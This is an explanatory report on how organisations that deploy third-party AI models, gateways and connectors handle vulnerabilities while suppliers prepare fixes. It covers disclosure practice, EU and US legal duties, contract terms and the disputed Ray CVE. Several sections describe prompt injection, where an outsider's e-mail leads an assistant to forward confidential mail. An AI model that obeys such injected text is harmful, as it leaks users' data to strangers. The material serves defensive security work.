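# Vulnerabilities in third-party AI models and APIs: what the deploying organisation must do while the supplier works on a fix

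## AI suppliers, deployers and how a vulnerability is handled

Many organisations run AI models, assistants and related software that other organisations built and often still host. The *supplier* is the organisation that develops, maintains or hosts such a component, and the *deployer* is the one that uses it in its own work or service. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that someone can use to make a system breach its security requirements, for instance to read data they have no right to see. Usually only the supplier can repair a vulnerability in a supplied component, but the deployer decides what the component can access and bears much of the harm if an attacker exploits the vulnerability before the supplier fixes it.

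Suppose a company's staff use an assistant that reads incoming e-mail, summarises it and drafts replies. The company's developers wrote the assistant, but the language model behind it is a *hosted model*, which runs on the supplier's machines. The assistant reaches the model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Requests pass through a gateway, open-source software on the company's server that forwards them, stores the company's key to the model and logs the traffic. A connector from another firm fetches the mail using an *access token*, a string of characters that the mail service issued. Whoever holds the token can act on the mailbox within set permissions, without a password, until the token expires or someone revokes it.

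Different parties control different parts of this system. The model's supplier decides which version the assistant uses and can change it overnight. Outside maintainers write the gateway's code, but the company chooses when to install a new release. The connector's supplier keeps the token, which the company can revoke through the mail service. Only the company decides whether the assistant can read one shared inbox or everybody's, and whether it can send mail or only draft it. Under the rule of *least privilege*, a component gets only the data, tools and permissions that its task needs, so an assistant that drafts replies would not be allowed to send them.

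### Five forms of supply

That example includes a hosted model, a gateway and a connector. Deployers also use AI as an assistant built into office software and as a model they download and run themselves.

| Form of supply | Who can see the flaw | Who can change the component | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The supplier; everyone else sees only inputs and outputs | The supplier | The deployer, by no longer calling it; the supplier, for all customers |
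| Assistant built into office software | The supplier; the deployer sees as much as the product's logs show | The supplier; the deployer can alter settings | The deployer's administrator, if the product has such a setting; the supplier |
| Downloadable model | Anyone who has the files and tests them | The developer, in a new version; the deployer, in its own copy | The deployer |
| Open-source framework or gateway | Anyone who reads the code | The maintainers; the deployer, in its own copy | The deployer |
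| Connector holding access tokens | The connector's supplier; the service that issued the token sees the traffic | The connector's supplier | The deployer or the issuing service, by revoking the token |

Hosted models give the deployer the least to inspect. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that users of these services cannot readily see which version they are using, and that nobody outside the supplier can reproduce a problem once it has been repaired. A deployer that saw a model leak a document on Monday may find on Thursday that it no longer does, with no release number to mark the change. Office assistants have the same problem, and the same supplier often also runs the mail and the document store, with no gateway controlled by the deployer in between.

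A deployer that downloads a model holds its own copy of the files, which the developer cannot recall or repair. The flaw may also be in the framework or application that loads the model. NVIDIA argues that individual models should in most cases have no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because the real vulnerabilities are in those frameworks and applications. NVIDIA has an interest in this view because it publishes models itself, but CVE's own working group on AI takes a similar position. According to minutes of the CVE Board, the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models.

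A deployer of open-source software has the right to repair its own copy, but this helps only if it employs someone who can. Otherwise it has to wait for the maintainers, who may be few and unpaid. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation said that reports produced with AI tools were adding to the work of maintainers who were already short of money and staff.

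Connectors need separate care because uninstalling one does not necessarily end its access. A copied access token works until it expires or someone revokes it. Deployers may also not know what is connected. The trade news site TechInformed reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82% of enterprises had AI agents in their systems that they had not known about. Token Security, a security company, commissioned the survey, so the figure should be treated with some caution. While it runs, an agent may also rely on third-party tools or load software packages that its deployer never chose.

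AI suppliers often depend on other suppliers, as when the maker of an office assistant rents its model from another firm. One flaw in that model can then recur in dozens of products. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes this risk. In it, Lauren McIlvenny of the university's Software Engineering Institute notes that people who find AI flaws often report them to a single vendor without checking who else is affected. An organisation that deploys the office assistant may therefore not be told about a flaw in the underlying model.

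### From discovery to customer action

Security specialists had a settled way of handling vulnerabilities long before language models. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the CERT/CC coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, adapts an international standard and covers discovery, reporting, validation, repair, publication and deployment of the fix. Suppose a researcher discovers that the gateway in the e-mail example will release its stored keys to an outsider.

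The researcher reports this privately to the gateway's maintainers and agrees with them when to publish, a process called *coordinated disclosure*. If the maintainers do not answer, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found no disclosure channel at 96 (36%). *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners, recommends that suppliers set a time for acknowledging reports, such as two to three business days. It also recommends keeping reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident.

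The maintainers then triage the report by checking that it is true and deciding how urgently to act. They may rate the flaw's severity using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage would follow. A supplier's score describes the flaw in general. It does not reflect whether a particular company's gateway holds a test key or the key to its customer records, so two deployers can reasonably treat the same score very differently. CISA warns suppliers against assuming that customers have put the recommended protections in place.

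A *fix* is a change by the supplier meant to remove the vulnerability. While the supplier is preparing a fix, or if none is possible, it may offer a configuration change or another measure that lowers the risk. CISA advises suppliers to let the researcher check the remedy before release and to look for other flaws of the same class.

Then the maintainers publish an *advisory*, a notice that describes the vulnerability, what it affects and what customers should do. It normally carries a CVE identifier. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, authorised organisations, which may include the supplier, assign these identifiers so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same vulnerability. The identifier does not indicate urgency. As Ray Carney of the security company Tenable told the July forum, a deployer also needs to know whether attackers are using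 the flaw and whether they could reach it in the deployer's own systems. CISA asks suppliers to publish advisories where customers can read them without logging in, and to avoid silent fixes, in which a supplier repairs a flaw without mentioning it. Fewer customers install a repair when they do not know what it is for.

Finally, the deployer installs the new gateway release and replaces the keys, because any keys already copied would still work after the repair. If the flaw had been in the hosted model, there might have been nothing to install. The supplier would have changed the service for every customer at once, and the deployer would have had to find out what had changed and whether the change helped.

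In practice, the steps can recur or happen out of order, as CERT/CC acknowledges. For example, each recipient of a report may have to validate it independently. CERT/CC lists no tasks for the deployer during the remediation phase, while the supplier prepares a patch. The tasks it does list for the deployer are ranking fixes for deployment, receiving the advisory and deploying the fix or a mitigation. A reporter or coordinator may inform a deployer early, but CERT/CC marks that path as optional. Keeping the flaw secret in the meantime offers limited protection, because attackers may discover it independently, as CISA notes. Law and contract partly determine what a deployer must do in this period and what its supplier must tell it.

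### Software bugs and weaknesses in model behaviour

The gateway flaw is a conventional software bug. A programmer made a mistake at an identifiable place in the code, and the same request produces the same result under the same conditions. Once somebody corrects the code, organisations can tell from the release number which copies have the flaw.

Model behaviour rarely offers such a boundary. *Prompt injection* means placing text in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. In the e-mail example, an outsider with no access to the company's systems could send a message that leads the assistant to forward confidential mail. David C's December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains why this is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, a database runs text from a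 web form as a command. Programmers can prevent this completely by making the database keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next, whoever wrote each part.

Suppliers can train a model to favour its operator's instructions, mark outside text as data or try to detect attacks. David C regards all of these as ways to make an attack less likely to succeed, and is wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He therefore puts more weight on ordinary software that restricts what the system can do. He endorses the rule that a model reading e-mail from strangers should have no more privileges than those strangers would.

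A model may follow a hostile instruction in one attempt and ignore it in the next. Cattell and colleagues compare this with a spam filter, which people expect to miss some messages. The supplier learns little from one missed message, but a repeatable way around the filter is worth reporting. The remedy may be to retrain the model, change its design or narrow its stated purpose. If the model then ignores the hostile instruction once, that does not show that the remedy worked.

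Even so, a flaw that involves a model can sometimes have an ordinary fix. CIRCL's copy of one CVE record describes a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a software development platform. It lists affected versions from 16.0 up to, but not including, 17.6.5, with similar limits for two later release lines. Those limits suggest that GitLab closed this route by changing its own product, even if the model behind it could still be misled by hostile text. A deployer therefore needs to find out where a weakness lies before concluding that it will not be fixed.

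Suppliers differ in which AI weaknesses they accept reports about. Piao and colleagues found that 71% of the policies that addressed AI weaknesses accepted reports of prompt injection, but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce output its supplier has forbidden.

### The 2022 forecast and what followed

In March 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) warned security teams to expect slower and imperfect fixes for AI. Their brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Securing AI*, also predicted that responsibility would shift from vendors towards users, including organisations' own security teams. Their main example was image recognition, where the winning defence in one competition cut a classifier's accuracy from 79% to 62%, yet it still misclassified altered images more than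 half the time. They also reported that OpenAI had left a bug connected with its GPT-3 model in place because it did not think the problem serious enough to justify retraining, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. Lohn and Hoffman compared the users of such systems with organisations that keep running software its maker no longer supports, and so take on the risk themselves.

The forecast about fixes has held up well for prompt injection. Almost four years later, David C reached much the same conclusion by reasoning from how language models work rather than from the image experiments. The shift of responsibility is harder to measure. CISA still expects the supplier to develop the fix and publish the advisory, but some institutions now also address customers who are waiting for a fix. For example, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* recommends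 that AI companies that find flaws in other people's products describe protective measures for customers who cannot update immediately.

Two other claims in the brief hold up less well today. Lohn and Hoffman thought that attacks on machine learning were brittle and mattered more as warnings than as practical threats. In December 2025, David C wrote that people regularly reported prompt injection attacks in systems using generative AI. Lohn and Hoffman also stressed that a flaw might be unique to one user's customised model. That remains possible, but a single flaw that affects every customer is the greater worry when thousands of them share one hosted model.

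New bodies have taken on part of this work. Carnegie Mellon University announced a response team for AI security incidents in *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. Its researchers later helped build FLARE-AI, a public website that turns an account of an AI flaw into a standard report and can send it to developers, government agencies or CERT/CC. In the United States, a clearinghouse named Gold Eagle receives and checks vulnerability reports produced with AI, but it does not replace ordinary disclosure, according to the law-firm alert *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

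Those AI-assisted reports have added a cause of delay that the 2022 brief did not consider. Participants at the CVE Program's July forum described sharply higher workloads, with duplicates and false findings mixed with real ones. Daniel Larson of CISA warned that overloaded suppliers may struggle even to validate reports within the expected disclosure times. A deployer may therefore wait a long time for a fix to a repairable bug because its supplier has not yet reached the report.

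## What the law and contracts require of suppliers and deployers

Responsibility for a vulnerability can mean having caused it, being able to repair it, being able to limit its harm, or being answerable to the people it harms. In the e-mail example, suppose the company pays an IT contractor to run the gateway. A volunteer who has since left the project wrote the code that lets outsiders read the stored keys. The maintainers can correct the official release, and the contractor can disconnect the gateway within the hour. The customers whose letters leak will complain to the company because it is the only one of these parties they know.

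The supplier may therefore be at fault even if that does not settle who should disconnect the gateway tonight. Which party could prevent the harm at the lowest cost is a separate question.

The law seldom holds the person who made the mistake responsible. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of European Commission guidance issued in July, gives the example of open-source contributors who do not control a project's releases. They are not responsible for the result under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of hardware and software products. That Act mainly concerns repair. The EU AI Act requires some deployers to limit harm, while data protection and product liability law largely determine who is accountable to the people affected.

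### Who is a deployer under the AI Act, and from when

The term *deployer* is narrower in the AI Act than in ordinary security work. It means a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", other than for personal, non-professional purposes. An AI system infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A gateway that only forwards requests does not do this, so installing one does not make a company a deployer under the Act.

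The Act calls the supplier a *provider*, meaning an organisation that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains both definitions. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The company in the e-mail example wrote its own assistant, so it is probably the assistant's provider as well as its deployer, even though it rents the model. If it had bought a finished assistant, it would only be the deployer.

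Articles 25 and 26 of the EU AI Act, the most relevant here, concern *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, or because it is a safety component in a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. Most office software, such as an assistant that summarises e-mail, is in neither group, so these articles do not oblige its deployer to act on a vulnerability.

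They do not yet apply to high-risk systems either. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

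If a supplier put a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. A unit sold later is also exempt if the supplier lawfully sold another of the same type and model before that date. A private employer could therefore keep using a recruitment tool from 2025 without coming under Article 26, as long as the design stays the same. A repair that replaces the underlying model might end this exemption because it could count as a significant design change. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

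### What Article 26 requires of deployers

The Omnibus left Article 26 as it was. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer of a high-risk system must use it according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. What the deployer must do when something goes wrong depends on what it has found:

- If monitoring turns up something relevant to the provider's own monitoring after sale, the deployer informs the provider.
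- If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and it must suspend use. The risks in question are mainly those to health, safety and fundamental rights.
- If it identifies a *serious incident*, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

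The duty to suspend use is the clearest legal support for acting before the supplier has produced a fix. Under the article, a deployer must suspend use once it has reason to suspect a risk, and it needs neither the provider's agreement nor proof of the cause. A hospital that had grounds to think outsiders could alter the output of a high-risk diagnostic system would have to stop using it, even if the provider were still investigating.

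It is less certain how far the duty extends to security flaws. A flaw that exposes only trade secrets may not present the kind of risk that Article 26 covers. The article also refers to risk from using the system in accordance with its instructions, and a provider could argue that an attacker's interference is not such use. The better reading is probably that the deployer is still following the instructions when an attacker exploits the system, but the article is not explicit. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on Article 26, which could clarify this.

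A serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A large leak of applicants' personal data might count as such a breach. A vulnerability that nobody has exploited would not be an incident, but the deployer could still have to suspend use of the system. If the deployer cannot reach the provider after a serious incident, it must report the incident itself under Article 73, whose rules for providers then apply to it with the necessary changes.

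Deployers must also keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. This duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. With a hosted model, the most useful records may be on the supplier's machines, and Article 26 gives the deployer no right to them.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can unintentionally take on the provider's much heavier duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying such a system, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

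The last of these is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose the human resources department notices that the e-mail assistant summarises job applications well and asks it to rank the candidates. The assistant now has a high-risk use, even though no one has changed its code. If the company had bought the assistant from a supplier, it would replace the supplier as the provider of that specific system.

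The amended Article 25 then requires the original supplier to provide enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. This would help an organisation trying to understand a vulnerability. But the supplier owes none of it if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the product terms can therefore leave the company with a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

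A *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not foresee in its original conformity assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose. Removing an assistant's permission to send mail would rarely qualify, but retraining a downloaded model to resist an attack might. A deployer planning such a repair to a high-risk system should ask the provider whether the assessment covered it.

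Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process for it must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the purpose is to let providers that depend on others meet their own obligations. The Omnibus added AI models to the list by name and made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

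The deployer is not a party to the agreement between the system's provider and the firm that supplies its model. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system, for example, has a contract with the system's provider. If the flaw is in the model, the bank can normally demand information only from that provider. Before buying, it can ask whether the provider's agreement with the model supplier covers vulnerabilities and how quickly the provider would pass on a warning.

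### Repair and warning under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to *products with digital elements*, meaning hardware or software that a supplier places on the EU market. It covers ordinary office software that falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, but it does not cover every form of AI supply. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidance treats software as a product when users download, install or otherwise receive it to run on their side. Software that users only access remotely is usually outside the Act. The guidance is not binding, but authorities are likely to follow it.

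On this reading, a model reached only through an API would normally be outside the Act. An installed office application is covered, and the remote processing it relies on may be too. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* lists three conditions for covering that processing: it takes place at a distance, the product cannot perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed and developed it or had this done under its responsibility. A model built by the application's supplier would probably meet these conditions, but a standard model rented from another firm might not, because that firm developed it for its own purposes.

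It is hard to say whether the Act covers downloadable models, because it defines software as computer code and most of a model file consists of numbers produced by training. Many of these models are also free, like the e-mail company's gateway. Free open-source software generally does not count as being on the market under the Act, though charging for the software or making money from users' personal data can change that. A company that sells one edition of a gateway and gives away another is the manufacturer of the paid edition and has lighter duties, as an open-source *steward*, for the free one.

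The duties are in Articles 13 and 14 of the official text on EUR-Lex. Under Article 13, a manufacturer must take due care that components from other firms, including free open-source components, do not compromise its product. When it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell whoever makes or maintains that component and address the vulnerability in its own product. If it writes a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation. A manufacturer could not simply tell customers to wait for the maintainers of a faulty library to fix it.

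Article 13 also requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. They must give users a single point of contact, including for reporting vulnerabilities. It may not consist only of automated tools, so a deployer that can reach only a support chatbot would have grounds for a legal complaint.

Under Article 14, when a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must notify ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a designated national response team through one online platform. An early warning is due within 24 hours, fuller information within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due one month after the 72-hour report.

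The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, and tell them about any measures they can take to protect themselves. This notice is what a deployer needs most, but it has no deadline in hours. If the manufacturer does not inform users in a timely manner, the national response team may do so where this is proportionate and necessary.

A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's private report, however convincing, does not meet this condition, so the manufacturer could spend months preparing a fix without any duty under Article 14 to warn customers.

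The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, but Article 13 applies only from 11 December 2027. Until then, the Act can oblige a manufacturer to tell customers that attackers are using a flaw, but not to repair it. The reporting duty also covers products on the market before December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

The EU Cyber Resilience Act puts the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities on manufacturers, not deployers. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* is too broad in saying that "all entities" must now report them. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes the platform as a tool for manufacturers and, later, for open-source stewards. Anyone else, including a deployer, may report a vulnerability voluntarily under Article 15. If a deployer reports active exploitation this way, the response team must inform the manufacturer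 without undue delay. The report creates no new obligations for the deployer.

A deployer counts as a manufacturer if it markets a product under its own name, including one that others developed for it, or if it both substantially modifies a product and makes the result available on the market. The e-mail company can therefore rewrite the gateway for its own use without becoming a manufacturer. If it sells the rewritten gateway to its clients, it takes on the duties in Articles 13 and 14 for the part it modified, or for the whole product if the change affects the security of the whole.

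The result is similar if a firm builds the gateway into a new application and sells that application, because the Commission regards a firm that assembles components into a new product as the product's manufacturer. The firm does not have to make each open-source component comply separately, but the product that contains them must comply as a whole.

Some products come under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant Cyber Resilience Act conditions also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, so the supplier does not have to prove compliance twice. The deployer must still meet its duties under Article 26 of the AI Act.

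### Personal data, financial firms and injured people

A leak through an AI service can bring the deployer under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) long before December 2027. In the e-mail example, the company is the *controller* because it decides why and how to use its customers' data. A model supplier that handles the letters only on the company's instructions is a *processor*. Article 28 requires a contract between them that obliges the processor to help the controller with its security and breach duties and to allow audits. Both must secure the data to a standard that suits the risk. For the controller, that can mean restricting what a faulty component can reach while the supplier works on a fix.

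Article 33 of the GDPR requires a processor to notify the controller without undue delay after becoming aware of a personal data breach. The controller has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification to the authority only for high-risk breaches. Both the current rule and the proposal require an actual breach, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than just a vulnerability. A processor that fixes a flaw and finds no sign that anyone used it may therefore have nothing to notify under Article 33.

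If a controller and a processor are both responsible for damage from the same processing, Article 82 of the GDPR lets an injured person claim the full amount from either. That person does not need to work out whether the gateway, the model or the deploying company's settings caused the leak. Whichever party pays can then recover the other's share.

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU have had additional duties since January 2025 under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Article 28 makes a financial firm fully responsible at all times for meeting its obligations, whatever technology services it buys. Article 30 sets out terms that its contracts with technology suppliers must contain. For instance, the supplier must help with an incident connected to its service, free or at a price agreed beforehand. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract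 must also cover notice periods, rights to inspect and audit, and the supplier's part in security testing.

DORA thus requires from financial firms much of what other deployers have to negotiate for. It also connects with the AI Act, under which a financial institution already subject to EU rules on internal governance can meet the monitoring duty in Article 26 by following those rules. The institution keeps the system's logs with its other regulatory records.

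In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency took a similar position in joint guidance of June 2023. A bank that uses a third party remains responsible for operating safely and complying with the law, as if it did the work itself. The agencies describe what a bank should consider when planning the relationship, choosing a supplier, negotiating the contract, monitoring the supplier and ending the relationship. Unlike DORA, the guidance does not have the force of law. A US bank that left incident notice out of a contract would have to defend that choice to its examiners, whereas an EU bank might have broken a specific rule.

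The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product even when people use it over a network, so it covers hosted software that the Cyber Resilience Act usually leaves out. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Courts will apply the national versions, so the details of a claim will depend partly on the country.

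The directive makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault when a defective product causes certain kinds of harm to individuals. A manufacturer is usually not liable if the defect arose after the product left its control, but it cannot use this defence if the defect comes from an update within its control or from its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. An attacker's part in causing the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

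However, the directive will help little with most AI leaks. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, with exclusions for property and data used for professional purposes. Companies cannot claim under it, and a loss of privacy is not enough by itself for a claim. The customers whose letters leaked would claim under the GDPR, and the company would rely on its contract with the supplier.

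### What a contract can settle

These laws leave much open between supplier and deployer. From phrases such as "without undue delay" and "in a timely manner", a security team cannot tell whether to expect notice the same day or several days later. A contract can set a specific deadline.

| Term | What the parties can agree |
|---|---|
| Notice period | How many hours the supplier has to warn the deployer, and whether they run from suspicion or from confirmation |
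| Security contact | A staffed address on each side, separate from ordinary customer support, with cover outside office hours |
| Version notices | Warning before the supplier changes a model or connector, and a record of which version ran when |
| Log access | Which records the supplier keeps, for how long, and how soon it will hand them over after a request |
| Permission to test | Which security tests the deployer may run on the service, on which accounts, without breaching the terms of use |
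| Liability cap | The most that one party will pay the other, and any losses to which the limit does not apply |

The starting point of a notice period can matter more than its length. A supplier's promise to warn customers within 24 hours of confirming a vulnerability helps little if confirmation takes six weeks. A deployer that can disable a connector itself would be better protected by a longer period that starts when the supplier has credible grounds to suspect a vulnerability, even if some warnings prove to be false alarms.

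Notice should also cover flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, because neither the GDPR's breach rules nor Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. The supplier may reasonably ask the deployer to keep the warning confidential until the supplier publishes an advisory, but the deployer should make sure it can still inform regulators and its own contractors. In the e-mail example, the IT contractor has to know about the flaw before it can disconnect the gateway.

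A liability cap can leave the company bearing most of a loss that the supplier caused. Suppose the company pays a model supplier €20,000 a year, the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, and a leak that is wholly the supplier's fault costs the company €300,000. The company recovers €20,000 and bears the other €280,000. The cap does not bind the company's customers, who are not party to the contract and can still claim what the law allows.

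A company cannot transfer its legal duties to regulators by contract. A deployer may pay a supplier to prepare an incident report, but the deployer is still responsible to the authority if the report is late. DORA makes this explicit for financial firms. Similarly, under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers may appoint a representative in the EU but may not delegate most of their Article 13 duties, including vulnerability handling, to that representative. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

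The AI Act lets companies allocate obligations by contract in one place. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*, a company that puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system becomes its provider "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently. Article 26 has no such wording for the deployer's duty to suspend use.

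Many deployers have little power to negotiate these terms. A ten-person firm that buys a hosted model online accepts the supplier's standard terms, including the liability cap. It can still read them before deciding which data and systems to connect. If the terms don't require the supplier to warn customers of vulnerabilities or give them access to logs, the firm has a reason to keep customer records out of the service's reach from the start.

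### How suppliers divide the work

Large suppliers tend to describe security as a *shared responsibility*, an idea from cloud computing. The cloud company secures the buildings, machines and underlying software, while the customer looks after its data, user accounts and settings. Microsoft's guidance applies this to AI by separating three layers: the platform that runs a model, the application built on it and the way people use the application. Security tasks in each layer generally fall to whoever does the work there, so a customer that builds its own assistant on a rented model takes on more tasks than one that buys a finished assistant.

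This division of tasks is sensible and matches what each side can change. But it is guidance from one of the parties, so it does not alter what either owes a regulator or an injured customer. A deployer that wants to enforce any part of it needs the same commitment in its contract.

Some security firms argue that suppliers define their responsibilities to suit themselves. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion piece from one such firm, claims that AI vendors almost universally told its researchers that the flaws they reported were not the vendors' problem. The vendors reportedly accepted responsibility for the model but treated prompt injection, browser flaws and user error as out of scope. The piece names no vendors and gives no count. "Almost universally" is too strong, because Piao and colleagues found that most policies addressing AI weaknesses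 accept reports of prompt injection, although a supplier can accept a report and still decline to change anything.

The firm's own proposal divides responsibility much as the cloud model does. For a finished chatbot, the vendor would secure the platform and interface, and the customer would control access and what data its staff enter. For assistants with plug-ins, the vendor would enforce permissions and isolate the plug-ins, and the customer would vet them. An organisation that builds its own agents would be responsible for their design and data flows, while the model's supplier would remain responsible for the model and its safeguards.

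Prompt injection is hard to fit into such a scheme. If a stranger's e-mail makes the assistant forward confidential letters, the model followed an instruction it should have ignored, but the company gave it permission to send mail, so each side can blame the other's layer. The contract can deal with this by requiring the supplier to investigate any injection the company can reproduce, and the company to withdraw the assistant's permission to send mail as soon as it finds one.

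## When the supplier denies that there is a vulnerability

A supplier may investigate a deployer's report and conclude that nothing is wrong with the product. The supplier will then issue no advisory or fix, and any contractual notice period that starts when it confirms a vulnerability will never start. Sometimes the supplier is right, as when a program that deletes files on command deletes the wrong file because a user told it to. In other cases, the product is safe only under conditions that the deployer's systems do not meet.

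### Defects, defaults, limitations and intended behaviour

A *defect* makes a product behave in a way its supplier did not intend, as when a gateway gives its stored keys to an outsider. An *unsafe default* leaves a suitable protection off until the customer turns it on. A *documented limitation* is a missing protection that the supplier has warned customers about. *Intended behaviour* is what the supplier designed the product to do, but it can still be dangerous in some settings. For example, a program that runs its users' code is useful on a closed network, but may also run a stranger's code on an open one.

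The kind of problem affects whether the supplier will issue a fix and whether a vulnerability scanner will find it. Many scanners compare the version numbers of installed software with a catalogue such as CVE. Others check settings, or connect to a running service and test how it responds.

| Description | Will the supplier issue a fix? | Will a scanner find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | Usually, in a new release | Usually, from the version number, once the defect has a CVE entry |
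| Unsafe default | Perhaps, by changing the default in a later release; the customer can change the setting at once | Only if the scanner checks settings or tests the running service |
| Documented limitation | Seldom, though the supplier may later add the protection as a new feature | Seldom from the version number; a test of the running service may find it |
| Intended behaviour that is dangerous in some settings | Not for the behaviour itself; firms that built products on it may repair theirs | Only in products that have CVE entries of their own |

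One behaviour can fit several of these descriptions, and the supplier and its critics often choose different ones.

### The dispute over Ray

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI and other computing work across a group of machines called a *cluster*. Users submit jobs through its Jobs API, and Ray runs the code in them. In 2023, Ray did not check who was submitting jobs, so anyone who could reach a cluster's control panel over the network could run programs on its machines and read the data and keys stored there.

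Late that year, several groups of security researchers reported five problems to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. Anyscale fixed four. In its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), it refused to treat the fifth, the missing check on who submits jobs, as a vulnerability "or even a bug". The company argued that Ray exists to run code for its users, so its security boundary lies outside the cluster, and customers must keep untrusted machines from reaching it. By this argument, someone already inside the boundary gains nothing from the missing check, because Ray would run their code anyway.

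Anyscale also worried that a built-in login would give customers false confidence and lead them to neglect their network defences. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add authentication as a feature in a future release, but gave no date.

The problem nevertheless received a CVE entry with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), is tagged "disputed" and gives Anyscale's position that customers should run Ray only on strictly controlled networks. The tag means that the CVE Program takes no side, according to *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, a March 2024 report by the security company Oligo Security. Many scanners ignore disputed entries, and at the time Google's OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, did not contain this one.

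Catalogue coverage has improved since, but it still has gaps. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) now lists only Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected. A second entry, OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), covers every release up to 2.49.2 and names no fixed version. Later releases also ran without authentication by default, so a scanner relying on either entry could miss a newer cluster that was open to anyone. A check that contacts the running service does not depend on these lists, and Tenable's *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024) has offered one since April 2024.

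### Exposed servers and compromised servers

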